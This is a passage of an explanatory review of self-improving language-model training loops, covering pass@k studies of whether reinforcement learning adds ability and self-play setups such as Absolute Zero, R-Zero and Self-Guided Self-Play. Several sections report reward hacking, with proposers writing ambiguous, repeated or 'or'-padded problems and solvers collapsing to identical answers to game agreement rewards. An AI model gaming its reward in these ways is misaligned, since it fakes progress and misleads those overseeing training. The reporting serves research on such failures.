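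AlphaProof also relied on people for its formal language. Its network first trained on Mathlib, a library of definitions and proofs that people wrote in Lean. NanoProof's developers extracted 92,927 structured proofs from the same library and call such data necessary for pre-training a prover of this type. Without it, a program that started from random tactics would almost never complete a proof, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it would have almost no successes to learn from.

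These inputs limit the loops differently than human demonstrations do. An answer key fixes the answer but leaves the model free to find a better method than the key's author used. A formal library restricts which problems a prover can state, but not how cleverly it can prove them. A problem set stops helping once the model can solve every problem in it. Models might get past this limit by writing their own problems. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model already does this, because some of the questions it answered were so specialized that they doubt anyone at the company had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

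### Past human level at fixed scale

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof are the clearest tests of whether a language model can improve without growing, since neither loop adds parameters to its network. As far as the published descriptions show, neither adds human demonstrations during the main stage of training. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold, to well above the average contestant's, though the best contestants solve every problem. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together outscored most Olympiad contestants, who are among the best young mathematicians in the world, but they fell short of a gold medal and took much longer. The two loops therefore raised language models to the level of very strong students, whereas AlphaGo Zero beat a program that had defeated top professionals.

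The 2026 results go further. If most of them hold, a language model has solved problems that specialists had failed to solve, which puts it above human level on those problems. But OpenAI has not disclosed the model's name, and the published accounts do not separate the effect of training loops from that of a larger network, more pretraining text or more computation per problem. The same difficulty applies to other companies. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see only what the laboratories choose to publish about self-improvement, and that the most advanced work is the hardest to see.

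The case that a loop can take a model past the best human mathematicians without making it larger rests on published experiments, which show that loops can produce large gains in a network of fixed size, and on unpublished systems, which appear to have surpassed experts on some problems. No public experiment has yet shown both in the same language model.

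## Does the training add ability or only bring out what was there?

A loop that trains a model on its own successes can make it reliable at problems it used to solve only occasionally, or enable it to solve problems it used to fail however often it tried. Both can raise the model's first-attempt score above its starting level. If training only makes rare successes common, the loop stops improving the model once it reliably solves everything it could occasionally solve at the start. If training also brings new problems within reach, each round gives the next one new material to train on, as in AlphaGo Zero.

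### Measuring ability with many attempts

Researchers study the difference with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 1 it measures reliability. At large k it roughly measures which problems the model can solve at all. To estimate it, they draw n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

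where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one. The average over all problems is pass@k.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
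|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who needs a correct answer on the first try, but the original is better for someone with a verifier and enough computation for 256 attempts. The original is also the better starting point for another round of the loop, because the trained model no longer produces any solutions to the second problem.

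### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. In mathematics, they tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six problem sets, ranging from school exercises to the AIME. They allowed up to 128 attempts on some sets and 1,024 on others, and ran similar tests in programming and on mathematics problems with images.

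The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models (the models before reinforcement learning) caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

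Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through one training run, testing it on its training problems and on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
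| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so most of the later gain did not carry over. The losses at k = 256 are small by comparison, and Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms the team tested, avoided them, finishing about half a point above the base model on all three problem sets.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each 7-billion-parameter model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning on five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The programming results agree with the math results, and a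 program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored higher than its base model at every k tested. A loop without a stronger teacher can't use this method, but the result shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities when training adds them.

### The sharpening account

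One explanation for these results is sharpening, in which training moves probability towards good answers that the model could already give. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) traces the formal version to a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues. Yue and colleagues tested one implication of sharpening on two AIME problems. They used the base model's probabilities to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions were, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more typical solutions. This is what sharpening would produce, though two problems are a small sample.

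The simplest kind of sharpening needs neither a verifier nor training. It raises the probability of each answer to some power, then rescales the results so that they total 1. With a power of 4, probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 84% and 16%. This helps if the more likely answer is right and hurts if the less likely one is. With a verifier, training can raise the probability of the less likely answer, but only if the model produces that answer at least once, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out.

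In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple form of sharpening could replace reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model by raising its output probabilities to the power of 4 gave no consistent improvement on AIME. On an easier test, it recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

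The team then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the AIME gain. Using the base model's own top choice at such points, after the same opening word, raised the score only to 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. In a sample of successful solutions, most of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, made it perform worse. The trained model had therefore learned which choice to make at particular points in a solution, not just a general preference for likely answers.

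The trained model's lead over the base model still disappeared at k = 256, where it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, but it had to run both models for every token. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, while its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result shows that a trained model's own pass@k can understate the value of what it learned, because training also made its attempts less varied. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

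### Problems the base model almost never solves

In a post about their experiments, Yuan, Chen and colleagues object that the pass@k results hold only for tasks where the base model already does well. There is some support for this objection. On MATH500, one of the sets Yue and colleagues used, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts, so training could add less than four percentage points.

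Longer training on harder problems might give a different result. Liu and colleagues claim in the title of their 2025 ProRL paper that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite it as a case where new abilities appear to emerge. Longer training alone is unlikely to be the reason, because pass@256 fell as training continued in the run that Yue and colleagues followed. The choice of problems may matter more. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's when pretraining had covered the task only thinly and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

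Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) created such conditions in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with artificial functions that transform strings of letters. For example, a model may be able to turn "abc" into "cba" by reversing it, and into "aabbcc" by doubling each letter, but fail to combine the two and write "ccbbaa". The researchers report that reinforcement learning on simple combinations taught the model combinations it had not seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions had these effects. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which used the same 24 functions, reinforcement learning after imitation also substantially improved performance on combinations.

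*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the idea on ordinary problems with checkable answers, linked in chains so that each problem requires the answer to the one before it. Models trained on chains of two did much better on chains of three than models trained on the separate problems. The average score rose from 40.3% to 69.4% at 4 billion parameters and from 58.5% to 78.4% at 30 billion. But a rise from 40% is weaker evidence of a new ability than a rise from near zero would be, because the model may only have become more reliable at something it could already do.

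Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether training could also produce a method the model had not learned. They made up two types of arithmetic problem using 11 relabelled numbers. Evaluation problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forward. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backward. The team taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model one or both methods on problems of two to five steps. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, and tested them on problems of six to nine steps.

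| Method taught | Type of problem | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |

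Training on harder problems taught the models to apply a known method to longer problems and, if they knew both methods, to choose the right one. No model discovered the method it had not been taught. The gain from 38.9% to 96.0% came from carrying out a familiar method more reliably.

The same study found that reinforcement learning did not teach a model to combine skills if the earlier examples included no combined problems. When those examples included two-part problems, the model extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string experiments. Difficulty may explain the difference, because Yuan and colleagues trained on simple combinations, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts, where a model that had never combined skills may have had too few successes to learn from.

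In other tests, too, practising skills separately was not enough for models to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after training, yet did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar result on data-structure tasks, where models had to practise the combined task to learn how its parts interact.

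### Self-training without an answer key

All of these experiments used a verifier. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested training without one. It used logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. Google's Gemma 3 wrote several answers to each puzzle, judged them itself and trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. It trained on puzzles with two or three people and was tested on puzzles with up to eight. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version.

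| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own judgement | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three rounds, own judgement | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round of own judgement, then one with the answer key | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

The answer key only selected among solutions the model had written, so much of the gap between self-judged training and training with the key comes from poor selection. Better judgement can narrow the gap. A 12-billion-parameter version that criticized and revised its answers over several turns reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with the key.

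Training on small puzzles also improved accuracy on large ones, but most of the large ones remained unsolved. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training may bring out latent abilities but does not reliably teach a model to solve much harder problems without an outside signal. They scored only single attempts, so their results don't show whether the original model would have solved the large puzzles with more tries. Allowing 256 attempts per puzzle (pass@256) would not help much, because a puzzle with six people has only 64 possible answers and a model could find the right one by guessing.

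A model can make more progress if it has a way to build correct answers that it cannot yet give directly. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained a small network to find routes through a single room. They then joined rooms with corridors, combined the network's own routes into longer ones by a fixed rule, and trained it to give the longer routes in one pass. This is close to iterated amplification, with people specifying how to split the problems and combine the answers. After 12 rounds, a network that had started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. Training the network on its own direct answers to the larger grids produced little or no such improvement.

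The result depended heavily on starting accuracy. A network that began at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. If errors in different rooms are independent, a 13-room route assembled from single-room answers is right about 92% of the time for the first network (0.994¹³) and 5% for the second (0.799¹³).

Shin and colleagues also found limits on how far the networks could go beyond their training answers. In one task, a network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The combining rule compared the longest runs in the string's two halves, so it missed any longer run that crossed the join. The network's accuracy approached zero when the correct run was three symbols longer than any run within either half. On addition problems, however, a network trained without examples of carrying across a join could still solve sums that required it, perhaps because it had learned to carry elsewhere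 in the number.

### When does a rare solution count as an ability?

Yue and colleagues infer that a model could already solve a problem if it succeeds within a practical number of attempts. This is reasonable for a success rate of 2%, but less so as the rate falls. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate per step to 90%, it will complete the solution about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The solution was arguably there before the practice, but it appeared too rarely to be of practical use. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that strengthening individual steps can create long chains of reasoning that were previously absent.

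The inference fails for AlphaGo Zero. Its random starting policy could in principle have played any legal game, including those the trained version won against AlphaGo Lee. With 250 legal moves at each turn, however, a random player would make a particular sequence of 100 moves about once in 10²⁴⁰ attempts. If ability meant anything a policy could produce in principle, AlphaGo Zero would have learned nothing from its training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that enough random typing would also produce every correct solution, and their argument relies on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

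Language models might stay closer to their starting point than AlphaGo Zero did. One proposed explanation is that there are so many possible texts that a model needs pretraining to find any rewarded answers, but pretraining also keeps most of its attempts close to what it has already learned. If this is right, the limit comes from how current methods explore, and methods that explore better could raise it.

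A decisive experiment would use problems that have hard-to-guess answers and that the base model has failed many thousands of times. If the model fails all of 10,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below 0.03%. The developer would then train it on other problems, without a stronger teacher, and test the base and trained models on the original ones. If training only brings out existing ability, the base model should catch up within a practical number of attempts, and the trained model should solve few problems that the base model cannot. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve a substantial share of the problems in a few attempts and keep its lead over thousands more.

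To test a loop, the experiment would have to run for several rounds at the same model size, with harder unseen problems each time. If training only sharpened existing ability, the gains would shrink as the model became reliable at what it could already do, whereas compounding gains would let it keep solving new problems. Shin and colleagues observed small networks solving progressively harder problems, but people had supplied the rule that made the harder training answers possible.

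## Why do models that write their own problems stop improving?

As a model improves, its training loop needs harder problems. People can write them, but that is slow and brings human work back into the loop. In 2025, several groups had the model write the problems as well, with one role, the proposer, writing them and another, the solver, trying to solve them. The two could in principle keep improving together, much as both sides did in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, but many of these loops have levelled off or got worse.

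### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one language model for both roles. Each problem consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to supply a missing part:

- the output, given the program and the input
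- an input that produces a given output, given the program
- the program, given a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, with further pairs held back to test it.

Suppose a program adds up the odd numbers in a list. For the input [1, 2, 3], Python returns 4. A solver asked for an input that produces 4 could answer [3, 1], and Python would accept this because it runs the program on the solver's answer. Python also rejects programs that crash or give different outputs in two runs. The loop started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

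The solver attempts each problem eight times. If it succeeds in a fraction s of those attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that the reward is zero if the solver never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver solves only once.

After 500 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialized in programming averaged 50.4 on programming and mathematics tests, up from 40.2. The best comparison model of that size, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the training loop used only programs.

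Training the model to write better problems contributed little. In a test with the general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. The score still reached 45.4 when the team prompted the model for problems and trained it only to solve them. Model size made more difference. On the kinds of problem they had practised, a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept improving. All runs ended at 500 steps, so they don't show where the larger models would have stopped improving.

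### R-Zero: the solver's answers vote

Python cannot grade an ordinary mathematics question written in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver answer each question ten times and treated its most common answer as correct. They used two copies of the same base model, one as proposer and one as solver. If a share p of the answers agrees with the most common one, the proposer earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for repetition. The two systems reward different levels of difficulty:

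| Solver's success rate (Absolute Zero) or agreement rate (R-Zero) | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at 50% with a mathematical result. The amount a solver can still learn from a question is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its chance of earning the reward, and this product is largest when p is one half. But "learn" here means learning to earn the reward, and R-Zero rewards the solver for agreeing with the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

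In each round, the proposer trains briefly and writes 8,000 questions. The developer keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to about 49 in three rounds (the paper's tables give slightly different figures for the peak), then fell in the fourth. The table also shows a version with one model in both roles. The percentages of training answers that were right are estimates, because another company's model, Gemini, judged them.

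| Round | Score, two models | Training answers correct | Score, one model | Training answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the next two rounds together added about one point.

Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong training answers explain only part of the decline. As the questions get harder, the solver's most common answer is less often right, and the solver learns its own mistakes because it trains on that answer. However, the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving slightly when only about half of its training answers were right, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% were right. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also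 loses variety and amplifies its biases. Larger models began to decline later, but every size tested eventually got worse.

### How a proposer earns reward with bad problems

The simplest way for a proposer to keep its reward high is to keep writing the same high-reward question. R-Zero's repetition penalty groups similarly worded questions in a batch and subtracts the group's share of the batch from each question's reward. If 32 of 128 questions are nearly the same, each loses 0.25. Without the penalty, the average mathematics score was 45.8 instead of 49.1. The penalty compares wording within one batch, so it can miss the same idea in different words or a question that returns in every batch.

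The proposer can also earn reward by writing ambiguous questions. Asked how many different results two dice can give, a solver might answer 36 half the time and 21 the other half, depending on whether it treats the dice as distinguishable. That 50% agreement earns the proposer the full reward for a badly written question. R-Zero's rule of keeping only questions with three to seven matching answers would keep this question, though it does remove those whose answers vary more widely. With the rule, the model averaged 31.2 on general reasoning tests, compared with 26.7 without it and 26.3 before training.

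Later systems change the proposer's reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several versions of the solver and adds a reward for questions on which they disagree. This makes the reward depend less on one solver's tendencies, but two versions can disagree because they interpret an ambiguous question differently. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge alongside the proposer and solver.

The training reward is a poor measure of whether the solver is improving. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's reward dropped sharply each time the proposer supplied new, harder questions, but these drops don't mean that the solver got worse. In R-Zero, a rise in reward can simply mean that the solver's answers agree with each other more often. A developer needs a test with known answers to tell whether the solver has improved.

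### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, removed the uncertainty about answers by using Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and ran the loop for much longer than earlier work had. They gave the proposer a fixed set of 3,323 target problems to work towards and added a third role, the guide, which scores the proposer's problems. All three roles started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean.

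Each round of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, goes as follows:

1. The proposer looks at each target that the solver has never proved and writes a simpler, related problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new problem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it proved in more than half of its attempts. The proposer trains on its reward.

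The proposer's reward for a problem is

(1 − s) × guide score

where s is the solver's success rate. The first factor is set to 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide gives 0 to 5 points for relevance, adds 2 minus a complexity rating between 0 and 4, and adds another point if the problem has no unnecessary assumptions. A conclusion with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets a guide score of 0 whatever its other merits.

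Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of eight attempts, so the first factor is 0.75. If the problem has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions, the guide gives it 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the reward is 5.25 before rescaling. A problem that is just as hard but has a convoluted conclusion gets no reward, although without the guide it would get the same reward as the first.

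The team ran 200 rounds and compared the result with reinforcement learning on the targets alone, using the best of three methods they had tuned. They counted a target as solved if the solver had proved it at least once at any point in training. To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

to the share of targets solved, R, after C attempts. Here R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as C grows, while C_mid and B describe when and how quickly it gets there. The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which the paper describes as 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. The loop passed the other method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

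Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts, and Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of these in 8 million attempts. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because Self-Guided Self-Play had twice as many attempts and because a second run of reinforcement learning alone would probably solve some targets that the first had missed.

### What the guide and the targets contributed

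Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Result on the targets |
|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Without the guide, and with a proposer that does not train | Worse than both versions above, better than reinforcement learning alone |
| Without the guide, and with a proposer that does not see the targets | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

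Without the guide, the proposer began to exploit its reward after about 4 million attempts by writing more and more problems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or". These grew to more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. To prove "A or B or C", a solver needs to prove only one of the three, so such a problem can be hard merely because it hides the provable part among irrelevant ones. Without the guide, the solver proved more of the proposer's problems than in the full method, but fewer of the targets.

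The guide prevented this, but its effect on the final result was small. The fitted ceilings with and without the guide differ by 1.6 percentage points, and refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points. The guided version was ahead throughout training, which makes a real benefit more likely. Showing the proposer the targets mattered more. A proposer that didn't see them wrote many difficult, provable problems, but practising those didn't improve performance on the targets.

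When the proposer was not trained, the solver soon mastered the range of problems the proposer could write, and fewer useful ones remained. According to Bailey and colleagues, AlphaProof used a fixed problem writer of this kind when it practised on variations of a contest problem.

The solver can also stall the loop. The team tried training it with CISPO, a method that, like DeepSeek's, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. The solver's output quickly lost its variety, so it solved a given problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning. The result was about the same as using CISPO without any self-written problems. The team's usual method, which trains only on successes at harder problems, kept the solver's output varied enough for the proposer to learn.

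### How much did the loop achieve by itself?

In the paper's most striking comparison, the small model eventually solved more of the target problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the large model had four attempts at each problem, while the small one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds and trained on the same problems in between. A fairer test would give the large model many more attempts, or give both models a few attempts at problems that neither had trained on.

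All the main results are cumulative solve rates on the training problems. They show that the loop can find proofs that reinforcement learning alone did not, which is useful to someone who wants those proofs. The solver's success rate in each round also rose steadily, so it was not simply solving some problems while forgetting how to solve others. But the cumulative rates don't measure how much better it became at unfamiliar mathematics.

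People also shaped the loop. They wrote most of the original problems, which software then translated into Lean. To design the guide's prompt, the researchers did a long trial run, read the proposer's problems, and told the guide to give lower scores for the faults they found, including long lists of alternatives. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied 2,048 examples to teach the guide its answer format.

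The guide was not trained during the loop. Bailey and colleagues expect that it will need to learn for the loop to reach the hardest problems, because what makes a stepping stone useful changes as the solver improves. They suggest rewarding it for picking problems that soon lead to a solved target. Even with the guide, the fitted curve levels off with about a third of the targets unsolved, though this ceiling is an extrapolation. Some of those targets may be impossible to solve, because the team relied on other models to remove false statements and they may have missed some.

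### Filtering the problems or fixing the reward?

Bailey and colleagues improved the proposer's reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that the choice of problems that enter training matters more. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Python programs and predict their outputs, with or without a filter. The filter admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. Without it, every response the software can read as a problem enters training.

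The team combined the filter with different rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers to the same problem. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed. The team repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid expression gives a single whole number.

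| Filter | Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
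| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

All three combinations of rewards worked with the filter on, including one in which neither role received a real output. Every combination failed in Python when the filter was off.

The failures had two causes. A solver rewarded when its answers agree with each other can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. In Python, this solver's answers agreed almost completely within about 200 steps and were almost never right. All attempts then earn the same reward, so training stops changing the solver. The solver that had to match the real output failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output changes from run to run. For example, a program might print a set of words in a different order each time, so even a perfect solver could only guess the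 order.

This second kind of failure did not occur in the artificial language, where outputs are always stable. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the filter. That is true of Python but too strong as a general rule, because a correct answer key was enough to prevent collapse when every problem had a definite answer. Both the filter and the answer key depend on running the program. The experiment therefore shows that a loop can do without an answer key if something outside the model guarantees well-formed problems, but R-Zero had neither an answer key nor such a guarantee.

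With the filter off and a solver that relies on agreement, a proposer whose reward relies on real outputs made the loop collapse faster in Python than one whose reward relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox, because real outputs would be expected to make the loop more stable. They suggest that this proposer writes clean, well-structured problems, on which the solver's answers come to agree sooner. The evidence is thin, because it compares two runs that ended in about the same place. In the artificial language, the run with real outputs ended higher, at 38% against 18%.

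A filter that fails only partly can still cause trouble. When the team let 5% of the rejected programs through, test accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have had little warning. But letting 5% through did more harm in another run, where the team first kept the filter strict for 150 steps. Accuracy in that run ended at 48%, compared with 69% under a strict filter.

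Filtering prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. In the run where both rewards relied on real outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until step 440 by practising on stored problems, and then stagnated. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems passed a strict filter for the training set, mostly because the rest were no longer the right difficulty for the solver. Loosening the filter did not help, since the extra problems were bad ones. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing in outside problems, which would give up some of the independence that these loops aim for.

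### Can a model learn from its own output?

More fundamentally, some critics expect these loops to stall because a model's output contains nothing the model did not already have.

Model collapse, the best-known version of this concern, is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. Rare outputs disappear first. Suppose a model uses one method in 99% of its solutions and another in 1%. A sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of the rare method. If a new model learns only from such a sample, it will never use that method, and neither will any model trained on its output. If the rare method survives the first generation, it can still disappear in a later one. Eventually every solution uses the same method, and there is a 99% chance that it is the one that was more common at the start, even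 if the other is better.

Selection can keep a rare but reliable method from disappearing. Suppose the rare method gives a correct solution 90% of the time and the common one 10%, and a verifier removes the wrong solutions. With a large enough sample, the rare method's share rises from 1% to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. Model collapse is therefore a danger mainly for loops that select badly or not at all. But a verifier selects only for correctness, so if both methods are equally reliable, the rare one can still disappear by chance, and the model will lack it when a later problem requires it.

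There is also a mathematical argument. Let W be the facts about the world, M a model, and Y a text produced from M and random numbers. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model's output cannot contain more information about the world than the model does, and neither can a second model trained only on that output.

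The theorem is correct, but it counts everything that follows from known facts as already known, however much computation it takes to derive. In this sense, anyone who knows arithmetic already knows the factors of 8,051. Most people still have to try some numbers before they find 83 × 97, which they can quickly check by multiplying. A model can search and check in the same way, and after training on the result it can give the answer without searching. The rules of Go likewise determine the best move in every position, but AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of games to turn those rules into strong play.

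Lean adds almost no information about the world either, because fixed logical rules determine whether it accepts a proof. It is valuable because it applies those rules reliably, which language models often fail to do. R-Zero has the extra computation but lacks a similarly reliable check.

A useful problem has to contain something that the solver can learn and use again. Programs that scramble their input, such as encryption software, produce definite outputs that are easy to check, but predicting one output does not help with the next. Liu, Qi and colleagues put this condition in the title of a 2026 paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. The Stanford proposer that could not see the targets failed to meet it in a practical sense. Lean verified the solver's proofs of the proposer's theorems, but nothing made those theorems useful for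 the problems people wanted to solve.

R-Zero peaked after three rounds and Pu and colleagues' solver stagnated after 440 steps because their answers became unreliable or their proposers no longer supplied suitable problems. Better methods might delay both failures. The data-processing inequality does not explain these stalls, since neither model had come close to working out everything that follows from the rules of arithmetic or Python. The inequality does set a firm limit on what a model can learn from its own output about questions whose answers do not follow from what it has already learned. For example, a model can work out the consequences of a physical theory by itself, but it cannot learn that way whether an experiment will confirm the theory.

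## What can replace a verifier where answers cannot be checked?

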